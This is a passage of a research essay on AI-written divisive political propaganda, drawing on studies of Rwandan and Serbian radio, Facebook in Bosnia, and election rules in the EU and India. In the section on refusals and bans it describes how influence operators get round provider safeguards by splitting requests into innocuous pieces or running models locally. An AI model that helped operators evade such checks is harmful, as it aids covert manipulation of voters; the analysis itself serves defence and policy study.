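The Narva activists already had what a language model is supposed to supply. They wrote in the native language of nearly everyone in the city, where a grievance had once produced a 97 per cent vote, but they persuaded nobody to act. Residents cross the bridge to Russia to shop and visit relatives, and a local journalist told Deutsche Welle that pensions there are about a third of those in Estonia. Neither an outsider with perfect Russian nor a language model could talk residents out of what they know about life across the border.

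The people behind the Alberta videos knew much less about their subject but reached far more people. Their mistakes would have hurt them with Albertans, as a foreign accent hurt the Spanish-speaking candidates in Zárate's experiments. But an American who has never heard of Regina won't notice a presenter mispronouncing it, and the channel earns the same from an advertisement whoever watches it. Poor local knowledge is therefore a serious problem for a propagandist, but it barely reduces the income of a channel owner who is paid by the view.

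The Alberta campaign got its audience from YouTube, and the Narva campaign got its audience from journalists and ministers. Mainstream coverage would put the Narva campaign in Category 4 on the Breakout Scale, although most of the reporters were warning about the separatist idea or dismissing it. Deutsche Welle asked in a headline whether the city really wanted to join Russia, and answered in the article that it didn't. Someone who saw only the headline would have come away thinking the question was reasonable.

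Both campaigns also cast suspicion on the people the outsiders claimed to speak for. Ross and colleagues write that Alberta's genuine independence movement often faces undeserved accusations that foreigners manufactured it. In Narva, Mayor Katri Raik spent her mornings answering interview requests from foreign reporters and said that residents were worried about their city's image.

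## Whether divisive messages deepen the divide

Albertans' views on separation barely changed in the polls, yet many said the debate had caused tension in their relationships. Arguing about an issue can make people think worse of each other without changing their opinions on it. Most experiments on AI persuasion cannot detect this effect because they measure only how much people agree with a policy.

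### Persuasion and salience

A divisive campaign may try to make the divide more prominent in people's minds, make one group fear the other, or get one side's supporters to vote.

An experiment can separate persuasion from salience if it records votes as well as opinions. Suppose that, among people who have seen no messages, those who want schools to teach in X's language are 10 points more likely to vote for party B than those who don't. Among people who have seen B's messages, the gap is 25 points. If average opinion on schools is the same among people who saw the messages and people who didn't, the messages did not change average opinion, and the extra 15 points come from people giving the issue more weight when they vote. If B gained 7.5 points among those who want teaching in X's language and lost 7.5 among the others, and the first group makes up 60 per cent of voters, B's overall gain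 is 0.6 × 7.5 − 0.4 × 7.5 = 1.5 points.

Few experiments on AI persuasion measure salience, fear or turnout, though the British petition studies did measure action. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes a Stanford business school project in which Robb Willer and colleagues showed people messages supporting policies such as gun control and a carbon tax. AI-written messages worked about as well as human ones, and both had small effects. The AI messages had the strongest effect on people who already supported the policies. Willer thinks this could increase polarisation, though people can become surer about a carbon tax without coming to dislike those who oppose it.

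The second project did measure dislike. Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people a message that contradicted their views and told some of them that an AI had written it. In their fourth experiment, those people felt less animosity towards the other side than people who thought a person had written it. An operator who poses as a person gives up this advantage. But the researchers wrote the messages themselves and varied only the label, so the result does not show how people react to hostile text written by a model.

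The best evidence on how hostile messages affect relations between groups comes from older media, in places where the groups had recently fought or were still fighting.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994 Hutu extremists took over Rwanda's government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis died in about three months. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, and the most popular station was Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which members of the extremist movement had founded the year before. Its presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsis, and government officials spoke on air.

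In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the killing the station caused. Its founders may have put their two transmitters where they expected willing listeners, which would have skewed a simple comparison of villages with and without reception. He therefore compared villages within the same commune, the next administrative unit up, and allowed for each village's altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill happened to block the signal. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted in local courts.

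Across 1,065 villages, full RTLM coverage raised the number of participants in the Rwandan genocide by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the government's less extreme station, made no detectable difference, so the increase was probably due to what RTLM broadcast rather than access to a radio signal. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total, to RTLM.

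He attributes to the broadcasts 29 per cent of participants in organised militias, but 6.5 per cent of people who joined in individually. Of the roughly 22,000 militia members in that estimate, some 6,000 joined because their own village had reception and 16,000 because neighbouring villages did. A survey comparing listeners with non-listeners would have missed nearly three-quarters of the effect on militias. Interviews with perpetrators suggest how the effect spread. The political scientist Scott Straus found that radio spurred on a few hard-liners, who then went from place to place recruiting other men, most of whom said that radio was not their main reason for taking part.

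Little of this required anyone to change their opinion of Tutsis. Listeners learned that the new government would not punish killers, that killers could take their victims' property, and that Hutus who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. This was believable because the government backed the station.

The estimates rely on prosecutions, which are an imperfect count of killers. The most obvious bias is that fewer witnesses survived where the killing was worst, which would make the true effect larger than estimated. Using a household survey that did not rely on the courts, Yanagizawa-Drott also found higher mortality among the children of women in villages with reception. He also knew only where people could hear RTLM, not who listened. On average, only 34 per cent of households in the communes he studied owned a radio, so much of the "direct" effect may have passed by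 word of mouth.

### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

The Rwandan broadcasts were aimed at the group whose members went on to kill, but in eastern Croatia, Serbian radio provoked a reaction among the Croats it disparaged. Serbs and Croats fought there from 1991 to 1995. Afterwards, Serbian public radio kept promoting Serbian nationalism to listeners in Serbia, and its signal crossed the border. Croats could understand the broadcasts because the two languages are about as close as British and American English.

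DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, took a portable radio to 139 Croatian villages near the border and picked up Serbian public stations in 16 of them. In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won a vote share 2.3 percentage points higher in the villages with reception, against a baseline of about 7 per cent. Some of these votes apparently came from the moderate nationalists, and turnout did not change. Graffiti hostile to Serbs was 35 to 40 percentage points more likely in those villages. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect.

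The researchers turned the voting result into a persuasion rate, the share of the people reached who changed their behaviour:

f = (v₁ − v₀)/(e₁ − e₀) × t/(1 − v₀)

Here v₁ and v₀ are the extreme nationalists' vote shares with and without reception, e₁ and e₀ are the corresponding shares of people who listened, and t is turnout. A street survey found a difference in listening of 31.3 points. With a vote difference of 2.26 points, turnout of 56.2 per cent and v₀ at 5.7 per cent, f comes to 4.3 per cent. So among people who listened because their village had reception, about four in every hundred switched to an extreme party. "Persuasion" is an odd word for this, since the rate measures a reaction against Serbian broadcasters, none of whom were asking Croats to vote for Croatian nationalists.

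A laboratory experiment supports this reading. Eighty Croatian students at the University of Vukovar heard a 15-minute mix of news and songs from Croatian radio, a neutral Serbian station or Serbian public radio. None of the news mentioned the war between the two countries, but one song from Serbian public radio honoured a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia. Students who heard either Serbian recording became colder towards Serbs, and the public radio recording generally had the larger effect. Their views of Bosnians and Hungarians did not change.

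The village evidence is thinner than the percentages suggest, because it rests on 16 villages with reception and the listening figures come from 70 people. A second measure, based on calculated signal strength, gives a persuasion rate of 2.7 per cent. In a revised version of the paper, DellaVigna and colleagues report similar results for the 2011 election but only limited evidence of an effect in 2003, when the data were poorer. They also found that people who listened to Serbian radio tended to like Serbian music, which may be why so many Croats listened to stations that insulted them.

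This complicates the hopeful argument that translation software lets each side find out what politicians tell the other, because some of the Croatian villagers became more extreme as a result of what they learned about the other side. They could overhear their neighbours only because they shared a language, and translation software makes this possible for groups that don't.

### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia

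*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for the week around the July 2019 commemoration of genocide. These people ended up thinking worse of the other ethnic groups than users who stayed on Facebook did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Facebook increased ethnic hostility, as many people believe social media does.

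The effect was more common among people in ethnically uniform areas, according to *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization*, a summary from CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study. One possible explanation is that people in these areas meet members of other groups mostly online, so without Facebook they spend a tense week hearing only from neighbours.

The finding may not hold elsewhere. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the test in Cyprus in *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*, but could not reproduce the main effect, according to FORRT's entry on the Bosnian study in an online atlas of replications. Research on Myanmar, where many people blamed Facebook for violence against the Rohingya minority, is also mixed. *When Facebook Is the Internet* uses mobile phone coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook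 and finds no general link to ethnic conflict, with a possible exception for the Rohingya crisis. Samet, Arriola and Matanock (2025), also studying Myanmar, reach the conclusion in their title, *Social Media Alone Isn’t Making Us More Intolerant*.

These studies give good reason to doubt that social media as such turns ethnic groups against each other. They are weaker evidence about divisive messages, because removing a whole Facebook feed also removes friends, football and ordinary news, so it cannot show the effect of a particular hateful video.

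### False claims about religious processions

A survey experiment in India did isolate particular messages. In West Bengal, Hindu and Muslim festivals sometimes fall on the same days, and both communities hold processions. The state government, led by the Trinamool Congress, allowed both. During the 2021 state election campaign, the party's main challenger, the BJP, falsely claimed that the government favoured Muslims.

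Daxecker and Prasad (2025) surveyed 2,885 voters in person after the election for *Preaching to the converted*. Some voters heard only that the processions sometimes overlap. Others also heard a false claim, either from a BJP leader that the government allowed only the Muslim procession or from a Muslim party leader that it allowed only the Hindu one. Interviewers told some of those who heard a false claim that an independent investigation had found it untrue. They then asked all the voters what the government should do when processions overlap. The table shows the share of BJP voters who wanted the government to help Hindus.

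| What BJP voters heard | Wanted the government to favour Hindus |
|---|---|
| Only that processions overlap | 9.5% |
| Claim that the government favours Muslims | 31.2% |
| The same claim, with a correction | 9.4% |
| Claim that the government favours Hindus | 22.2% |
| The same claim, with a correction | 12.3% |

The false claim had little effect on Hindus who did not vote for the BJP, so it failed as a wedge. The BJP needed the cross-pressured Hindus who voted for the Trinamool Congress, but the claim attacked their party as well as a group they might have disliked. They seem to have responded as party supporters.

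The most revealing result is in the fourth row, where a claim that Hindus were already getting special treatment more than doubled the demand for it among BJP voters. If these voters had been reasoning about the facts, the claim should have reduced that demand. Daxecker and Prasad conclude that the messages activated a preference that some BJP voters already had, which is closer to a change in salience than to persuasion.

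The experiment did not measure turnout or fear of Muslims, and people answered straight after hearing the claim. Conditions were also ideal for the corrections, which the interviewer read to the same person immediately. Daxecker and Prasad suggest that such claims might help turn out a party's base but could also split it, since most BJP voters still wanted equal treatment. They also reanalysed an American experiment on Donald Trump's 2016 claims about a crime wave. The share of Trump supporters who thought crime had risen went from 64.6 to 71.2 per cent after they read his claims, and corrections did not lower it. The claims did not change the views of white voters who did not support him.

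### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Covert accounts have almost none of RTLM's advantages. STORM-2035's fake Scottish and Latino accounts had hardly any audience, and none could promise that the police would ignore violence. The Rwandan result is therefore a poor guide to the effects foreign personas can have.

The Rwandan case is more relevant to a ruling party. The Assam BJP's AI-generated video reached a mass audience while the party's government was evicting Bengali Muslims, so a viewer could reasonably take it as a sign of what the state would tolerate. The comparison is still limited, because rural Rwandans had few other sources of news and militias were waiting for recruits in the middle of a war, while Assam has opposition parties, courts and a press that reported on the video within weeks.

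Yanagizawa-Drott also found that militia violence rose sharply only where a large share of a village could hear the station, perhaps because people were readier to act when they knew that others had heard the same thing. A campaign that sent 120 versions to 120 audiences would create less of this common knowledge. The estimates are imprecise, but the pattern suggests that a single video everybody has seen may be more dangerous than many private messages.

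The effect in the Croatian case required neither official backing among the audience nor skill at sounding like one of them. An operator who wants group X to hate group Y can invent an offensive Y speaker instead of impersonating a trusted X speaker, which is harder. Russian operators did this when they faked a recording of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. Small mistakes matter less with this method because X voters are poor judges of how a real Y speaker talks. However, the Croats heard a genuine state broadcaster day after day, and an anonymous insult may be easier to dismiss.

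Conversation among group members could matter too. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, ran a field experiment with 3,056 people before the 2021 election in Tamil Nadu, randomly assigning some to a party's WhatsApp group and others to a copy that carried only the party officials' posts. The full groups moved politically moderate members towards the party by 0.2 standard deviations, while the officials' posts alone had no significant effect. Of the 113 messages a day in a full group, about seven came from officials. AI agents posing as ordinary members could supply the other 106. But the groups did not increase hostility towards the rival party's supporters, and they made people better at telling true news from false.

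### What a decisive study would measure

The ideal experiment would take place in a divided society, in the languages people use there. It would separately vary whether a model or a party's own staff wrote the messages and whether the messages came from the party or an unknown account. Comparing the writers would show what AI adds to ordinary propaganda, and comparing the senders would show how much the messages' effect depends on the sender's authority and audience.

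Researchers would then record how closely people's votes follow their views on the divide, how much they fear the other group, and whether they would hire, marry or live beside its members. They would get turnout on each side from official records. They should also ask the same questions of members of the group under attack, who may overhear the messages as the Croats did, and of neighbours who never saw them. Because effects can spread between neighbours, they would have to assign whole villages or chat groups, rather than individuals, to each version.

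Such a study would need about 37,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in turnout from 60 to 61 per cent. Assigning whole villages of 50 participants, instead of individuals, would nearly double that number, even if people in the same village were only slightly more alike in whether they voted (a correlation of 0.02).

Nobody could ethically run the full experiment, since it would mean spreading hatred in a place where hatred has killed people. Daxecker and Prasad limited the risk by using claims that politicians had already made. Researchers could also pay people to leave the party channels that carry AI-made content, as Asimovic and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook. Or they could look for a natural experiment like the one created by Rwanda's hills. For example, when a company adds a smaller language to its model or translation service, they could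 compare its speakers with similar communities whose languages have not yet been added, provided that the company did not choose the language because of the conflict.

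## Where defences can act

Companies, legislators and courts have acted without waiting for a decisive study, and each can act on a different part of a divisive campaign. If the main danger is that AI makes divisive text easy to produce, the companies that run the models can refuse requests for it and ban the people who make them. If finding an audience is the harder part, platforms matter more, because they control the accounts and decide who sees a post. Neither can do much about a governing party that posts under its own name, so restraining it falls to legislators and courts.

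### Refusals and account bans

ChatGPT's refusal to help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi shows that a model provider can hinder such a campaign without stopping it for long. The user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help in mid-October 2025, after Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The six-part plan included attacks over the cost of living, accusations of far-right leanings and cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia. The user stopped asking after the refusal, but a progress report by the end of the month closely matched the plan, except for the section on Inner Mongolia. OpenAI found matching memes online, some of them apparently generated with AI models other than its own. It banned the account, but the refusal had delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

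The request was easy to refuse because it described the whole scheme, which operators seldom do when they only want text. STORM-2035's staff asked for a dozen short comments in Spanish about Latino rights, which a real campaigner might also want. A provider therefore has to look at the account's other activity, such as prompts in Persian for posts attributed to invented Scots. Refusals also add little to an operator's costs. In Musser's model, most of the money goes to people reading drafts, and a refusal takes almost no time to read. So if the language model refused half of all requests, the cost per post would rise from 20 cents to about 22.

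A provider also cannot ban anyone from a model that runs on the operator's own computer, as some of the models used by this user's colleagues did, and a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Providers probably have the most leverage over operators working in smaller languages, who have a greater need for the strongest models, which are mostly closed.

### Removing accounts, language by language

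Platforms seem to have done more damage to the Takaichi campaign. By the user's own count, they took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The campaign might have failed anyway, but it had to replace those accounts, whereas it could get its text elsewhere.

Platforms can moderate content well only in languages that their staff and software can read. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official language of the member states. Russian is not an official language of any member state, so TikTok does not have to report how many of its moderators could have read the Narva campaign's posts. Most other countries do not require such figures.

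The evidence from outside Europe comes mainly from tests by researchers. In one, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate reported 187 posts in Hindi and English, and platforms removed one. Platforms have plenty of people who read both languages, so a shortage of moderators cannot explain the result, and hiring more moderators who read Assamese might not change much either.

Even in the EU, outsiders learn little about whether safeguards work. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concluded that the Digital Services Act had not yet shown how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from harming users and society. In November the Commission began consulting on new election guidelines for these platforms, with a focus on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled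 threats to election integrity* (2026).

Removing more accounts would also remove more genuine users. Suppose that 10,000 accounts post about a minority's language rights and 100 of them are fake. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag 90 fake accounts and 495 real ones. The error rate would probably be higher in a smaller language, where detection tools are weaker.

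Operators can also use the removal system against their targets. The Chinese user described provoking the dissident Hui Bo with insults until he argued back, then filing thousands of reports against his replies. By late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and searches for him turned up imitations. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the reports.

### The European law on political advertising

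Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Advertisers must label political advertisements and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, they must also tell recipients the main criteria and the reasoning behind the choice. Online, they may use only data that people supplied themselves, with explicit consent to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people by the sensitive categories in EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, religion and political opinions.

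Language is not one of those categories. A campaign cannot target advertisements at people a platform has classed as ethnic Russians, but an advertisement in Russian reaches mostly Russian speakers without any data on their ethnicity. The regulation is therefore better at stopping hidden targeting by religion than at stopping party B from telling each language group something different.

Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025 rather than try to comply with the EU's requirements for political advertising, though politicians can still post for free. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company called the requirements "unworkable" and objected to the limits on targeting. Google left the market as well. In the commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), the journalist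 Ingo Dachwitz argued that the companies were acting out of calculation and that politicians should be asking how to get more democratic social media, not when they can advertise again.

According to Dachwitz's title, the ban helps the AfD, Germany's far-right party, and Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) gives supporting figures. Political actors in Germany spent around €14 million on advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for 2.75 per cent of political spending on the major platforms, or about €385,000 if that share applies to the whole sum, and the Greens spent around ten times as much. Who Targets Me, which tracks political ads, thinks the loss of political advertising probably helped shape the result of the September 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, because feeds that reward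 angry posts stayed open to everyone.

The figures show which parties lost a tool, but not whether it had been winning them votes. The field experiments that Simon and Altay cite suggest that general-election advertising wins few votes. The loss of transparency is clearer. Meta's public library recorded who paid for an advertisement and whom it targeted, so a journalist could look up what party B was telling X voters. Free posts have no such record.

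The EU is building its own library of political ads, with details of sponsors, spending and funding sources, and a pilot opened on 12 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). Contributing is voluntary for now, and two of the biggest ad sellers have nothing to contribute. The European Commission scheduled a meeting for 4 November to review early experience with the political advertising law and make compliance easier, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

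### India's ban on appeals to religion and language

India restricts what candidates may say as well as how they advertise. Under the Representation of the People Act of 1951, a candidate commits a corrupt practice by asking people to vote, or not to vote, for someone on the grounds of religion, race, caste, community or language. A voter or a rival can petition a High Court, which can annul the result. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled by four to three that the ban covers appeals to the voters' identity as well as the candidate's own. The dissenting judges argued that people who have suffered because of their caste, religion or language must be able to raise this in an election. The court had already accepted in the 1960s that a candidate may promise to protect a language, so party B's promise about schools would probably be legal.

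The law does little to restrain AI content. A court hears the petition only after the vote, and the petitioner has to show that the candidate, an agent or someone acting with their consent made the appeal. That is hard when the video comes from a page with no named owner. The act also covers only elections to parliament and the state legislatures, so it did not apply to the Bodoland council election that followed the Assam video.

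Newer rules deal with synthetic media directly. In May 2024 the Election Commission of India told parties to remove fake content within three hours of noticing it (*ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024). In October 2025 it also required labels covering at least 10 per cent of an image or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip (Business Today, 2025). Parties must also keep records of their AI-generated material. The commission repeated these conditions for later state elections (Deccan Chronicle, *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls*), but The Quint still found unlabelled videos in the 2026 campaigns.

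Since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have had to label synthetic content too. The government's definition covers audio, visual and audio-visual content (Business Today, 2026), so the rule does not apply to a text message written by a language model. Platforms must also remove content within three hours when the authorities ask (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*). That is fast enough to matter during a campaign, but it gives governments the power over removal, and in Assam the governing party posted the most conspicuous video.

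### What a label changes

Since 2 August 2026 the EU has also required companies, through its AI Act, to make sure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Experiments suggest that this knowledge hardly changes how persuasive the chatbot is.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. On average the messages moved opinion by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (95 per cent interval, −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone believed the label. The researchers chose policies that do not polarise Americans, so the result is weak evidence about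 messages hostile to a religious group.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the AI Act's approach on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When a third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points and people thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. The label alone probably failed because at least 98 per cent of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

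A warning may not need to be very specific to work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may then emphasise one side. This general warning cut the change in opinion by about 46 per cent without measurably lowering trust in AI. In the experiment that tested it, also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The absolute reduction was small, about two points out of 100 for the warnings together.

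These results help most where an honest company stands between the persuader and the public. A provider could show the general warning in its own chatbot. STORM-2035 would not have disclosed its instructions, and the Assam BJP had no hidden purpose to disclose.

Labels on AI-generated pictures and video may backfire. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study with 11,044 participants, found that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the accompanying claims even when the claims were true. When only some images carried labels, the unlabelled ones looked more authentic. India's rules could have a similar effect if people come to assume that an unlabelled text is a neighbour's own words. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a fake confession after being warned that it was fake. The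 video still influenced their view of the person's guilt, even among those who said they believed the warning.

### Machines that look for agreement

Some researchers use language models to narrow divides. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts a set of possible joint statements, for example 32. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then counts the predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner. Members write criticisms, which the system uses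 to revise the statement.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred AI-written statements to those of human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards, and results were similar in a representative British sample. But the participants were Britons discussing public policy, so the findings may not apply to groups that have recently been at war with each other.

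Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, tried a related method with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They held separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, then brought all three groups together for the last one. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's, and a GPT-4-series model condensed the ones most likely to have support on every side. Representatives of each side reviewed the wording before a final vote.

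The team chose statements using max-min agreement, which scores a statement by its support in the group that likes it least. In an electorate of 60 X voters and 40 Y voters, a statement accepted by 90 per cent of X and 20 per cent of Y has 62 supporters, while one accepted by 60 per cent of each group has 60. Max-min agreement favours the second statement, which scores 60 per cent against 20 per cent for the first, even though the first has more supporters overall.

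Each final statement won at least 84 per cent agreement on every side. Five demands to world leaders won at least 90 per cent, and the highest-ranked was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. But the participants had already chosen to work for peace and there was no control group, so the result does not show that the method would work on ordinary voters. Konya and colleagues call it a case study rather than research.

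In the same project, native Hebrew and Arabic speakers compared statements the model had produced from English instructions with statements it had produced from Hebrew or Arabic instructions, without knowing which were which. They always preferred the ones produced from instructions in their own language.

A mediator also influences the outcome, because whoever builds it chooses how to count support. The two ways of counting the 100 voters favour different statements. The Habermas Machine at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but gave minorities more weight than that after the round of criticism. Max-min agreement gives every recognised group a veto, so the choice of which groups to recognise is political. Konya's team treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side to avoid marginalising them. In Zambia, a mediator that sorted people by tribe would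 get different results from one that sorted them by region.

A deeper objection is that aiming for consensus may itself conflict with free deliberation, a point *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to the scholar Volpe. A minority with a just complaint may gain more from clear disagreement than from a statement everyone can sign. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) also cites work in which several AI agents moved people towards consensus by increasing social pressure, as a malicious swarm might.

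People can also use chatbots to try to reduce divisions through individual conversations. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots reduced polarisation among Americans for at least a month, though static text and paid humans worked about as well. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) tested conversations that stressed a shared American identity on 658 white Americans. The conversations made participants less likely to see Latino immigrants as a separate group, but had no significant direct effect on behaviour.

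### Warnings and genuine grievances

A public warning can give a campaign the audience it lacked, as in Narva. Orchinik and Rand's result suggests a way to avoid this, because their general warning described a method without repeating anyone's claims. Estonian officials could have explained how anonymous channels recruit supporters without publicising a flag that a few dozen subscribers had seen. But this extrapolates from Americans talking to chatbots, and a general warning can also make people suspect genuine speakers, such as a Russian speaker in Narva who complains about citizenship rules.

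When covert operators promote a cause that already has sincere supporters, exposing the operation can harm those supporters. OpenAI accurately reported that Iranian accounts in the STORM-2035 operation had promoted Scottish independence, but a politician could use that report to discredit Scots who have wanted independence for decades. The report also showed that the posts got very few views, which makes it harder to use against them.
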